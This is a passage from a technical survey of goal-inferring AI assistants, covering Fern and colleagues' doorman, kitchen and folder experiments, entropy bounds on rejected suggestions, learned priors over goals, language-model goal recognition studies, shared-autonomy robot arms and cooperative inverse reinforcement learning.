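With rollout, students' individual averages in the doorman game ranged from 46% to 63%, according to Fern and colleagues' first report of the study, published in 2006. Some students kept to a fixed path whatever the assistant did, while others were more flexible. The assistant still saved about half the actions when a student took a longer route than necessary, and students said they liked this tolerance.

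The comparison with optimal play may understate or overstate the savings. Data from human subjects is costly, so the researchers did not record the students playing without help. A real student would probably need more actions than the calculated minimum, so the true savings are probably larger than the table shows. But counting actions leaves out the time a student spends noticing and checking what the assistant has done, which Lumière's experts had found was considerable when the help was bad. The kitchen figures also exclude pouring, the one step that a student always had to do in person.

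The kitchen result was much weaker in the 2006 report, where both methods saved only about 40% in a game with seven recipes. Fern and colleagues gave two reasons. Most of the recipes shared ingredients, so the student's early actions revealed little about the dish, and the assistant often preferred to do nothing because a wrong ingredient would have to be put back. The later figures of 64% and 54% come from a game with eight recipes. The savings differ so much between the two versions that neither result is a reliable guide to how much an assistant would save in another setting.

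In the later kitchen study, rollout acted earlier, while the planning method waited until one dish was much more likely than the others. This is probably because the two methods make different assumptions about later help. Planning assumes that the assistant will soon know the dish and can help then, so by its estimate, waiting loses little. Rollout assumes that there will be no later help, so the cook will have to do whatever the assistant doesn't do now. That assumption is false, but it partly corrects the averaging rule's tendency to wait too long.

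Fern and colleagues also tried searching several turns ahead, using simulated students whose policies they had learned from the real students. In the doorman game, the deepest search raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but it also raised the time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen, the search made no significant difference. The doorman gain may be overstated, because the program searched with exactly the policy that controlled the simulated student.

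### How much of the learning the games tested

The experiments provide good evidence that inferring goals and averaging over them can save effort, but much less evidence that learning the policy helps. Only one of the four conditions used a policy updated from the student's actions, and its lead of four percentage points over the other doorman condition is within the reported margins of about five points each. The two conditions also differed in how the assistant chose its actions, so the learned policy may not explain even that difference. The planned Boltzmann policy was enough to produce most of the benefit in these games, where playing well is easy.

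The games tested the prior over goals even less. The system told each student what to collect or cook, so an assistant that counted the goals would have learned how often the experimenters assigned each one. Fern and colleagues assigned the goals because people who chose their own in earlier informal trials had changed their minds halfway through.

A model in which a person's goal is fixed handles a change of mind badly. Suppose a cook wants to make either dish A or dish B, and each action towards a dish is eight times as probable if the cook wants that dish as if the cook wants the other. If the two dishes are equally likely at first, five actions towards A make the odds 8⁵, or 32,768 to 1, in favour of A. If the cook then switches to B, the probability of B is still only 0.2% after two actions towards it, and takes five to reach 50%.

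If there is instead a 5% chance before each action that the cook switches to the other dish, the probability of B is about 0.7% after five actions towards A and can't fall much further. One action towards B raises it to 32%, and a second to 81%. Baker and colleagues had found that human observers judged the moving dot's goal in much the same way. Fern and colleagues recognised that their assistant would adjust too slowly when the user's goal changed, and suggested representing such changes explicitly.

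A hidden-goal MDP also can't learn that one person minds interruptions more than another, because the goal is its only hidden variable. It could include a fixed penalty for each interruption, but the penalty would be the same for everyone. Hui and Boutilier's *Who's Asking For Help?* describes a text-editing assistant that suggests ways to complete a word. The assistant keeps probabilities for how frustrated the user is, how much help they need, how easily they get distracted and how much they like to work alone. It uses these to estimate how much a suggestion would help this user and how much the interruption would bother them. Frantic mouse movements, for instance, are evidence of frustration, while a long pause could mean that the person needs help or is distracted. Hui and Boutilier set the model's parameters using data from 45 people, but tested the result with only four.

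### Predicting folders

The third experiment used real records of work. *Fewer Clicks and Less Frustration* (Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich, 2006) had introduced the first version of the folder predictor described earlier. It learned a prior over folders by counting how often each was used, with more weight on recent use. Each time a user opened or saved a file, the program multiplied the weights of all the folders used for the current task by 0.85, then added 1 to the weight of the folder just used. The weight added by a single use therefore fell by about half after four more file accesses. The program divided each weight by the total to get a probability for each folder.

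The program then chose the three folders that minimised the expected number of clicks, which often meant suggesting a parent folder. If a parent has four subfolders, each equally likely to be the target, starting in one of them takes no clicks a quarter of the time and two clicks otherwise, or 1.5 on average. Starting in the parent always takes one click, so it is the better suggestion even though each subfolder is more likely to be the target. In tests with four users, Windows opened exactly the right folder more often than the program did, but the folder it opened was also several clicks away far more often.

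Fern and colleagues made two changes. Their assistant updates the posterior after every click and offers three new folders. The earlier program also considered only folders that the user had opened before, and the parents of those folders. Their assistant considers all 226, using a mixture of two priors:

P(f) = μ₀ · P₀(f) + (1 − μ₀) · P_l(f)

P₀ is the prior from the earlier program, P_l gives every folder the same probability, and μ₀ is the share of file accesses that went to a folder the user had opened before. If that share is 90%, P_l contributes 0.1/226, or about 0.0004, to each folder's probability. This is small, but it is enough for later clicks to raise the probability of a folder the user has not opened before.

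The assistant had to choose among all possible sets of three folders, which gave more than a billion combinations of current folder and suggestions. The group therefore used rollout with the original Boltzmann policy. They replayed the 810 logged requests and measured the average number of clicks needed to reach the right folder.

| Folders considered | One prediction | New predictions after each click |
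|---|---|---|
| Previously used folders and their parents | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

The full assistant needed 10% fewer clicks than the earlier program. Either change alone saved 2% to 4%. The changes work better together, presumably because a click on an unfamiliar path is useful evidence only if the assistant considers unfamiliar folders possible goals. The learned prior had already produced most of the improvement over Windows, which needed about 2.6 clicks in the earlier tests.

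An earlier comparison by Fern and colleagues found that the new assistant eliminated searches of more than six clicks, but the older program put the user straight into the right folder more often. The older program used the user's current task to choose from a shorter list, while the new assistant spread its predictions over all 226 folders. The mixture of priors in the later experiment gave the new assistant some of the information the older program had used.

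This experiment used real destinations but simulated the user's clicks. The simulated user accepted a suggestion whenever it shortened the path and otherwise took the best route, so the assistant could be sure that an ignored suggestion wouldn't have helped. Real people overlook shortcuts, or navigate by hand because they know the way, so an ignored suggestion would be weaker evidence. The gain from new predictions depends on interpreting this evidence correctly, and would probably be smaller with real users.

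### What a secretary does with a boss's habits

Fern and colleagues compare their assistant to a secretary, who learns the boss's habits in order to help. If the boss always looks for the tax folder in the wrong cabinet first, a program trained by behavioural cloning will learn to look there too. The assistant learns the same habit, but uses it to recognise that the boss wants the tax folder as soon as the boss opens the first wrong drawer. It can then fetch the folder from where it really is.

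For the same reason, the assistant can benefit from learning habits that nobody would want it to copy. If a student in the doorman game insists on going up before going right, an assistant that opens the door on the right will not save that student any work, even if the student has no good reason for the habit. The assistant needs to predict what the person will do, including their mistakes, and then choose its own actions based on what those actions would achieve.

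Assistance becomes much like imitation when the assistant can take exactly the same actions as the person with negligible effort by comparison, because it then makes sense for the assistant to do the whole task. The kitchen game comes close to this case, since the assistant could do nearly everything except pour. It still has to infer the dish before it can cook it, and it may find a quicker method than the person's. Copying is also a reasonable fallback when the environment is too complicated for planning. Fern and colleagues suggest that the assistant could then follow the person's example until it finds something better.

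The separation between habits and goals depends on the reward function, which the designer writes. In the folder experiment, every click carries the same penalty, so a longer route always scores worse. For the courier, a designer would probably list the destinations as goals and penalize each minute of driving. The assistant would learn that this courier takes the ring road to the depot and would accurately predict the right turn every morning. It would still recommend the bridge, even if the courier took the ring road for the view, because it can learn only which destination the courier wants.

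## What a prior over goals is worth and how to learn one, from 2010

The doorman and kitchen games could not show how much a good prior over goals is worth, because the experimenters assigned the goals. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) answers this question mathematically for a restricted class of problems. It proves an upper bound on the average number of unwanted suggestions an assistant makes when it knows the prior, and shows how much the bound rises when the assistant has the wrong prior.

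### Help that costs nothing to refuse

In a helper-action problem, a special case of the hidden-goal MDP, the assistant makes one suggestion before each of the person's actions. Every action has a matching suggestion, such as opening the door that the person would otherwise have to open. The person's goal and situation determine which actions they consider acceptable. If the assistant suggests one of these, the person takes it and the assistant scores 1. Otherwise the person chooses an acceptable action themselves, and the assistant scores 0.

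These rules exclude people who act so badly that their actions reveal little, people who ignore good help, and help that does harm. The doorman game follows the rules, because a wrong door leaves the student no worse off than with no assistant. Folder shortcuts and autocomplete do too, if we ignore the time it takes to read a suggestion. The kitchen game doesn't, because a student may have to put a wrong ingredient back.

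Regret is how much less reward an assistant gets than one that knows the goal. An assistant that knew the goal could make an acceptable suggestion every time, so in these problems the regret is the number of suggestions the person rejects.

Fern and Tadepalli's assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the person has done so far. For each possible suggestion, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals for which that action is acceptable, and it suggests the action with the highest total. This is cruder than Bayes' rule because the assistant removes goals that the person's actions rule out, but doesn't reweight the remaining goals by how well they fit those actions.

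### Why each rejection halves what is left

Suppose the goals still on the list have a total prior probability of M. The assistant suggests an action, and the person rejects it and does something else. Because the person always accepts suitable help, the rejection rules out every goal for which the suggestion was acceptable. The action the person took instead rules out every goal for which it was unacceptable.

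If the goals that favoured the suggestion made up at least half of M, removing them leaves at most half. If they made up less than half, so did the goals that favour the person's own action, since otherwise the assistant would have suggested that action. Only goals that favour the person's action can stay on the list, so the total falls to M/2 or less in either case.

The list starts with a total of 1, so after n rejections it has at most 1/2ⁿ. The true goal g is never ruled out, which means that its prior probability P(g) can't be larger than this total. Therefore:

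P(g) ≤ 1/2ⁿ, so n ≤ log₂(1/P(g))

A person whose goal has a prior probability of 1/8 will reject at most three suggestions, however long the task is. Averaging over goals gives the limit on expected regret:

expected rejections ≤ Σ P(g) · log₂(1/P(g)) = H(P)

H(P), the entropy of the prior in bits, is roughly the average number of yes-or-no answers a person would need to give to tell the assistant their goal as efficiently as possible. Fern and Tadepalli call the result satisfying for this reason. The assistant doesn't ask anything, but each rejection gives it at least as much information as one such answer.

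No assistant can do much better in every problem. Suppose a person chooses left or right three times to reach one of eight equally likely goals at the ends of a tree. Left and right are equally likely each time, so any assistant will be wrong 1.5 times on average. The entropy limit for this problem is 3. When Fern and colleagues returned to the subject in 2014, it was still unknown whether some method could close the gap.

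### The cost of a wrong prior

If the assistant uses a prior Q when the true one is P, the halving argument still works, but with Q's probabilities. The limit for each goal becomes log₂(1/Q(g)), and the average is:

Σ P(g) · log₂(1/Q(g)) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

KL(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of P(g) · log₂(P(g)/Q(g)) over all goals g. It is zero when the two priors are the same, and large when Q gives a low probability to a goal that occurs often.

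The table shows this calculation for eight goals, A to H. In the last column, the assistant has the right list of probabilities but swaps those of the most common goal, A, and one of the rarest, E.

| Goal | True probability | Most rejections if the prior is right | If the assistant assumes a uniform prior | If it swaps A and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
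| C | 1/8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1/16 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 1/64 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| F, G and H | 1/64 each | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Average limit | | 2 | 3 | 4.4 |

Knowing the true prior lowers the average limit from 3 to 2. Being confident about the wrong goal raises it to 4.4, so an assistant with a bad prior can have a worse guarantee than one with no prior. With a uniform prior, the limit is log₂ of the number of goals for every person and every episode, whatever the true prior is.

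These figures are limits, and the actual number of rejections depends on how the choices are arranged. For example, a series of menus, each offering one goal or "more", might offer E, B, C and D in turn, followed by two further choices that separate A, F, G and H. The assistant with the swapped prior can then be wrong six times on the way to A, while one with the right prior would not be wrong at all. If the person could instead pick any of the eight goals from a single menu, even the worst prior would cause only one rejection.

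### Hard to perfect, easy to do well

Fern and Tadepalli prove that finding the best series of suggestions is PSPACE-complete even for helper-action problems, as it is for hidden-goal MDPs in general. The proof requires an environment that involves chance. Without chance, and with a fixed limit on how many actions are acceptable at once, minimizing the largest possible number of rejections is NP-complete. The doorman game belongs to this restricted class, since a student has at most two good directions from any square. For NP-complete problems, a proposed solution is easy to check, but no known method always finds one quickly.

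The problem becomes easy if the person has only one acceptable action for each situation and goal. The person then does the same thing whatever the assistant suggests, so the assistant can't learn more by making a worse suggestion now. The simple rule therefore gives the best expected result.

The hardness result is a reason not to look for a perfect assistant, and the entropy limit shows how little a designer loses by using the simple rule instead. With 226 folders and no knowledge of the prior, the assistant would make at most seven wrong suggestions in a search, because log₂(226) is about 7.8. That is a strong guarantee for a long task, but it adds nothing for a folder three clicks away, where there can't be more than three rejections anyway.

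The guarantee also depends on people never taking an action that is unacceptable by their own standards. One careless click permanently removes the true goal from the list. A Boltzmann model would avoid this, but it would never remove any goal, so the halving argument would fail. Fern and colleagues therefore used full Bayesian updates in their experiments, for which they offered no comparable guarantee.

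### Learning from a population

With a new user, an assistant has no past goals to count. It could pool other users' data, as CAP's designers proposed, but a pooled average doesn't show how much people differ, which determines how far the assistant should rely on that average for someone new.

Suppose cooks in one town each make soup for about half their meals, while in another town half the cooks make soup every day and the rest never do. Soup makes up about half of all meals in both towns. A new cook makes three meals, none of them soup. In the first town this is probably chance, but in the second the cook almost certainly never makes soup. We can express the difference as a number of imaginary earlier meals, as in the Dirichlet prior on the policy. With 20 imaginary meals, half of them soup, the estimated chance of soup next time is 10/23, or 43%. With half an imaginary meal, it is 0.25/3.5,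 or 7%. Fern and colleagues left this kind of number to the designer, but we can learn it from data on many cooks.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, apply this idea to reward functions, which an observer never sees directly. Their model has three levels:

ψ ~ η

Rₘ ~ ψ

aₘ ~ Boltzmann policy for Rₘ with rationality βₘ

Here "~" means "is a random draw from". ψ is the population's prior over reward functions, Rₘ is the reward function behind demonstration m, and aₘ stands for the actions in that demonstration. The rationality βₘ also varies between demonstrations and has its own population distribution. The designer supplies only η, a broad distribution over the priors that the population might have. The mathematics is the same whether the demonstrations come from different people doing one task or from one person doing different tasks.

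The simplest way to fit the model is to make many random guesses. For each guess, the program draws a candidate ψ from η, draws a reward and a rationality for each demonstration, and weights the guess by how probable it makes all the recorded actions. As the data grows, hardly any guess fits all of it, and Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found this sampler very inefficient with longer demonstrations. They also used a Markov chain, as Ramachandran and Amir had.

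Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the model on randomly generated decision problems, with one 50-step demonstration per task. With 20 tasks, a flat model, which assumes that all demonstrations share one reward function, found better policies than the demonstrator's. The hierarchical model did clearly better still, and its advantage grew as they added tasks. The flat model slowly got worse, since each new task was further evidence against its assumption. They generated the tasks from a hierarchy of the same form as the model's, with Boltzmann demonstrators, so the test shows what the method can do when its assumptions are true. Real people may differ in ways that the model cannot represent.

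### Sorting demonstrations by intention

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, assume that a population has a small number of distinct intentions, each with its own reward function. Nobody labels the demonstrations. The program has to work out which ones belong together, what each group wants and how common each group is. It uses expectation–maximization, a standard method for data with missing labels:

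1. Choose a number of groups, K, and give each group random reward weights and a random prior probability.
2. For each demonstration and group, multiply the group's prior by the probability of every recorded action under the group's Boltzmann policy. Divide by the total over all groups to get the probability that the demonstration belongs to each group.
3. Set each group's prior to the average of its membership probabilities. If four demonstrations belong to a group with probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, its new prior is 0.4.
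4. Find new reward weights for each group by inverse reinforcement learning, counting each demonstration in proportion to its probability of membership.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.

When a new demonstration arrives, the program uses Bayes' rule to update the learned priors. It then averages the groups' reward functions, weighted by the posterior, and finds the best policy for that average.

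In a small grid with puddles, one simulated walker avoided the puddles and another ignored them. The program recovered both intentions from 12 unlabelled paths. When a path was ambiguous, such as one that missed the puddles but made sense for either walker, the program split the probability between groups. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had allowed for five groups, and the three spare ones were copies. An assistant that used the priors without accounting for the copies would underestimate how common the duplicated intentions were.

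They also had a person drive in a simulator in four styles. The safe driver avoided both collisions and going off the road, while the student avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road. The other two hit every car, and one of them also went off the road. The program then watched a new recording of the student and had to drive well by the student's standards. Learning the groups first worked much better than learning from the new recording alone or pooling all the recordings as if they came from one driver. Recordings of the other styles therefore helped only when the program kept the different intentions apart.

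The final averaging step can cancel out opposing goals. If the program gives equal probability to a driver who values collisions at −1 and one who values them at +1, the average is zero, and the resulting policy makes no effort to avoid other cars. Half the driving styles in the experiment were those of drivers who wanted to crash, but very few real drivers do, so a realistic prior would prevent this problem.

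The method also needs someone to choose K. In *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017) instead use a non-parametric model to infer the number of groups from the data. They point out that a single person's behaviour may also be too inconsistent for one reward function to explain, so the groups need not correspond to different people.

### A good place to start learning

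It is difficult to write down a prior over all possible reward functions when the rewards are complex, such as a neural network that scores images. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn a starting point for the network. Their algorithm, MandRIL, trains on many tasks, each with several demonstrations. For each task, it adjusts the starting point to fit some of the demonstrations and tests the adjusted reward on the others. It then changes the starting point in the direction that would have improved the test results. The aim is a network that may be poor at every task initially but needs only a small adjustment to become good at any of them.

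This acts like a prior because a network that takes only a few steps can't move far from its starting weights. Suppose a reward has a single weight that starts at 2, and the new demonstrations alone would put it at 6. If each step closes a quarter of the remaining gap, the weight is 3 after one step and about 4.7 after four, which is a compromise between earlier tasks and new evidence, as in Bayesian updating. After 20 steps it is 5.99, and the starting point has almost no influence. Xu and colleagues note that the match with a Bayesian prior is exact only in simple cases and is a rough approximation for deep networks. They found that performance kept improving up to 20 steps. A network with many weights can fit a few demonstrations in many ways, and the starting point probably still influences which one it finds.

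They tested MandRIL in simulated houses, where the program had to reach a place or object, or carry an object from one place to another. It trained on 1,004 tasks and then received five demonstrations of each new one. The table gives the percentage of new tasks completed.

| Method | New tasks in familiar houses | Tasks in new houses |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 4.3 | 9.4 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning from scratch | 65.4 | 76.5 |
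| The same, starting from a reward trained to suit all earlier tasks at once | 60.8 | 73.3 |
| MandRIL before seeing the new demonstrations | 20.7 | 25.3 |
| MandRIL | 77.3 | 82.6 |

The gain came mainly from the harder carrying tasks, where success in familiar houses rose from 42% to 52%. Starting from a reward that suited the earlier tasks on average was worse than starting from scratch. This is another case where a pooled average misleads, because the program needs to learn how the tasks differ.

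In a second experiment, with landmarks on a map seen from above, MandRIL had a large advantage with fewer than ten demonstrations, but learning from scratch caught up at about 20. A learned prior is therefore most valuable when there is little evidence about the particular person or task. Xu and colleagues assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, although MandRIL still did best with landmarks that were not in the training tasks.

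MandRIL produces one reward function and no probabilities, so an assistant could not use it to compare how likely different goals are. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) keeps an explicit prior P(g) and uses the maximum entropy model described earlier to calculate a posterior from a demonstration. The denominator is hard to calculate because it covers every path the person might have taken for each goal, so the method trains a network to estimate the posterior directly. Training builds the prior into the network, so changing the prior later may require retraining.

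### Language models as a source of priors

Charniak and Goldman lacked statistics on people's plans. A language model was trained on an enormous number of descriptions of what people do and why, so it could plausibly supply a prior without anyone observing a population first. An assistant could prompt the model for the likely goals, or include the person's actions in the prompt and get the posterior directly.

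*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the second of these jobs. The tests used small worlds, including ones about stacking blocks and delivering packages by truck. Each model received a formal description of a world, a list of candidate goals and part of a plan for one of them. It had to give every goal a probability, with no examples to learn from. Gusmão and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the true goal had the highest probability, alone or tied.

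For comparison, they used a method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. The method scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that have already appeared. The table shows the percentage of correct answers over all four worlds.

| Method | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45 | 69 | 99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67 | 77 | 97 |
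| GPT-5.4 | 47 | 45 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 36 | 45 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3 | 7 | 25 |

Gusmão and colleagues conclude that some models combine evidence as it accumulates, while GPT-4o continues to rely on its prior assumptions about the world. The early scores overstate how well the language models did, because the models often named many goals. In the blocks problems, given 10% of the actions, GPT-4o named an average of 5.3 of about 20 goals, and the true goal was among them 44% of the time. Naming that many at random would include the true goal about 26% of the time. The landmark method did as well as GPT-4o while naming an average of 1.3 goals.

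The same figures complicate the conclusion about GPT-4o. Given every action, it named only two goals and was correct 41% of the time, so its answers did become more informative. Its answers changed but often settled on the wrong goal, which is a different fault from ignoring the evidence.

This experiment tests how well models update but provides little evidence about the quality of their priors, because there is no fact about how many people want the red block on top in a block-stacking puzzle. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the prior, because it compares the goals that models choose with those that people choose. In each of 144 rounds of a game, the player chooses any one of six potions, some harder than others, and tries to discover its recipe. The study compared 175 people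 with 50 runs of each of five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

People explored the potions gradually and differed considerably from one another. Most models either found one recipe and kept repeating it or performed surprisingly badly, and runs of the same model were very similar. Asking models to reason step by step helped only a little, as did telling two of the models that they were university students in an experiment.

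If a designer estimated a prior by running a model many times and counting its choices, the result would probably be too narrow. It would give very low probabilities to goals that many people have, which means a large loss under the Kullback–Leibler formula. But choosing a goal is a different task from predicting what other people will choose, and a model that is bad at the first could still be good at the second. Molinaro and colleagues also say their findings still need confirmation outside the laboratory.

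A safer design uses the language model to suggest explanations and leaves the updating to Bayes' rule. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model takes a record of someone's behaviour and writes short computer programs that might have produced it. Each program predicts the person's next action. The method then multiplies each program's prior probability by the probability it gave the observed actions, so a program that predicts badly loses weight however plausible it seemed. A model that updates as poorly as GPT-4o could still be useful in this design, because it only has to suggest the programs.

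Other recent systems give the language model a different part of the calculation. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses one to estimate the policy, which is how likely someone with a given goal and set of beliefs is to take an action. *AutoToM* (2025) automates the choice of what to model, such as whether a person's beliefs matter for explaining an action, and revises that choice as it goes.

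### People with rare goals

A prior learned from a population works best for that population's typical members. Suppose the eight goals in the earlier table are those of a whole population, and one person always has goal E, so that person's own prior has an entropy of zero. For this person, the limit on rejected suggestions in each episode is six if the assistant uses the population's prior, but only three if it uses a uniform prior.

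The average can hide this completely. If the menus now offer A, B, C and D in turn, with two further choices to separate the other four goals, every choice is an even bet across the population, so any assistant is wrong once per episode on average. An assistant that uses the population's prior, and breaks ties in favour of the single goal on offer, is never wrong for people who want A but is wrong four to six times for people who want one of the four rarest goals. With a uniform prior, it would be wrong once for people who want A and at most twice for anyone.

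In a helper-action problem, people with rare goals get less help than others but are not made worse off. When wrong help sets a person back, as in the kitchen, people with rare goals can be worse off than with no assistant. The assistant may still look successful because most people benefit.

One remedy is to mix the learned prior with a uniform one. If each contributes half, the probability of E rises from 1/64 to about 0.07 and its limit falls from 6 rejections to 3.8, while the average limit for the population rises only from 2 to about 2.3. Fern and colleagues' folder assistant used such a mixture.

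Learning about the individual also helps. If the population's prior counts as 20 imaginary episodes, E's probability rises to 1/16 after the person has had that goal once and to 21% after five times. The disadvantage shrinks quickly for someone who keeps using the assistant, provided the assistant learns afterwards what each goal was and keeps separate counts for each person.

Neither remedy works for a goal missing from the assistant's list, and a language model drawing up the list could easily leave one out. If each suggestion has a 1% chance of being a particular rare goal, 30 independent suggestions will miss it 74% of the time. Molinaro and colleagues found that runs of the same model resemble one another, so asking the model again may not help much.

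## Inferring goals while helping, 2015–2026

The assistants described so far model the person as if they were working alone. In practice, people change what they do when they notice an assistant. They may skip a step the assistant usually does for them, resist a move they didn't want, or act mainly to show what they want. A policy learned from people working alone then no longer describes the person the assistant is helping.

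### Sharing control of a robot arm

In shared autonomy, a person and a program control the same machine at the same time. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) studied people who used two joysticks to steer a robot arm towards a canteen, a block or a cup. The program estimated which object the person wanted and adjusted the arm's movement.

A common method at the time was to predict which object the person most likely wanted and steer towards it more strongly as confidence grew. This gives little help while confidence is low, which can be most of the time if the objects are close together. Javdani and colleagues' program instead averaged over the objects, using the same expected-value rule as Fern and colleagues. If all three objects are in front of the arm, moving forward helps whichever one the person wants, so the arm can start at once.

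The program modelled the person's policy with the maximum entropy method. The researchers could have learned the cost function from demonstrations, but for the study they wrote a simple one based on the distance to the object. The paper does not specify where the prior over the objects came from. Each participant had to pick up every object once with each method, so a uniform prior would have been right.

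A program's help can also distort its evidence about the person's goal. Suppose the canteen and the cup are equally likely goals, and the program's help makes the arm drift towards the canteen. If the program infers the goal from the arm's position, and treats each step towards the canteen as twice as probable if the person wants the canteen than if they want the cup, five steps raise the canteen's probability from 50% to 97%, even if the person never touched the joysticks. To avoid this, Javdani and colleagues counted only joystick movements as evidence.

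Ten people with experience in robotics tried both methods. Averaging let them pick up the objects faster and with less joystick movement, but they did not like it more. When asked whether they would like to use each method, they rated averaging 4.1 out of 7 and the older method 4.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. One participant complained that the arm seemed to have a mind of its own.

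Some of those who preferred averaging had started letting the arm do most of the moving and only nudged it towards the right object. One of them never steered along the axis on which the arm approached all three objects by itself. People who preferred the older method often pushed against the arm. Contrary to the program's assumption, neither group behaved like someone operating the arm alone. Javdani and colleagues acknowledged this and proposed modelling the person and the program as two players in a game.

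### One reward function for two players

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described such a game a year later. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the assistant act in a shared environment and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are their respective actions and θ represents what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, but both know the prior over it. This gives the person a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, so the designer doesn't have to reward teaching or learning separately. Researchers now also call these games assistance games. A hidden-goal MDP is a special case in which θ is a goal and the person is part of the environment instead of a player.

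Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to show that doing a task as well as possible is not always the best way to teach it. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. While the assistant watches, a person makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The assistant then works alone and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

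Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. An expert would make two staples. An assistant that expects expert behaviour then learns only that θ is below 0.5. The average of the remaining values is 0.25, so the assistant makes 90 staples.

| The person makes | Value of these | The assistant's estimate of θ | The assistant makes | Value of these | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
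| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.1 later. For any θ below one half, making one of each leads to a total of 51, while making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ). The person should therefore make one of each if θ is between 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.55). Someone working alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. The assistant's responses are still the best ones after this change, so neither player has a reason to deviate.

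Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. An expert demonstration went straight to the best place and stayed there. A teaching demonstration also visited other good places, and an assistant using ordinary maximum entropy inference performed better after seeing it than after seeing the expert demonstration. Teaching worked best when the assistant assumed the person was moderately rational, because a perfectly rational person would take the same path under many different reward functions.

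In this approach the designer supplies the prior, and the person's policy comes from calculating how a good teacher would behave. But finding the best pair of strategies takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the person is rational. For games that the same two players repeat many times, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning methods that approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best pair of strategies would earn. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

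A solution to the game is useful only if the person follows their part of it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to follow an agreed strategy, and they leave open how the person and the robot would come to coordinate.

### When the person isn't teaching

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied what happens when the assistant is wrong about whether the person is teaching. In their terms, a literal person simply pursues their goal, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that inform the assistant.

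In their example, an assistant knows that it may walk on the pavement but thinks there is only a 50% chance that it may walk on the grass. It then sees a person take the pavement. A literal person, who isn't trying to teach, would do this half the time if the grass were allowed and always if it weren't, so the chance that it is allowed falls to one third. A pedagogic person would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so an assistant that expects teaching lowers the chance to zero, which is far too confident if the person was only walking home.

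Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is at least as costly as its opposite in any game where both players have the same payoff. With U as the payoff, and the person's behaviour listed before the assistant's assumption:

U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic)

The left and right inequalities hold because an assistant that responds as well as possible does best when its assumption is true. The middle one holds because, by definition, a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal-minded assistant as a literal person does.

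They then tested the idea on data from an earlier experiment with 60 people. Each participant moved through a grid in which each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, giving eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would see their demonstration and that they would also earn the learner's points. These teachers often visited several safe colours and looped over safe tiles. Both assistants started with a uniform prior over the eight reward functions. Their models of the person came from cognitive science, with parameters chosen to match the same demonstrations.

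The assistant that expected literal behaviour inferred the rewards more accurately for both groups. Its lead was not statistically significant for the teachers, but even a tie is a poor result for the other assistant, which was designed to learn from teaching. Part of the reason is that only 70% of the teachers fit the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations with that mixture, the assistant that expected teaching became about ten percentage points less accurate, falling to 90%. It would still have been ahead at that level, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify.

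A model that predicts people's actions more accurately would not necessarily infer their goals better. Milli and Dragan construct a case with two goals and an ambiguous action that people with either goal take a third of the time. After seeing the action, a model with the correct frequencies gives each goal a probability of one half. A model that wrongly doubles the frequency for the second goal gives that goal a probability of two thirds, which fits the data better because the second goal is twice as common in their data, while the calculation assumes a uniform prior. The wrong policy makes up for the wrong prior, and with the correct prior the accurate policy would infer the goals better.

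### Helping around the house

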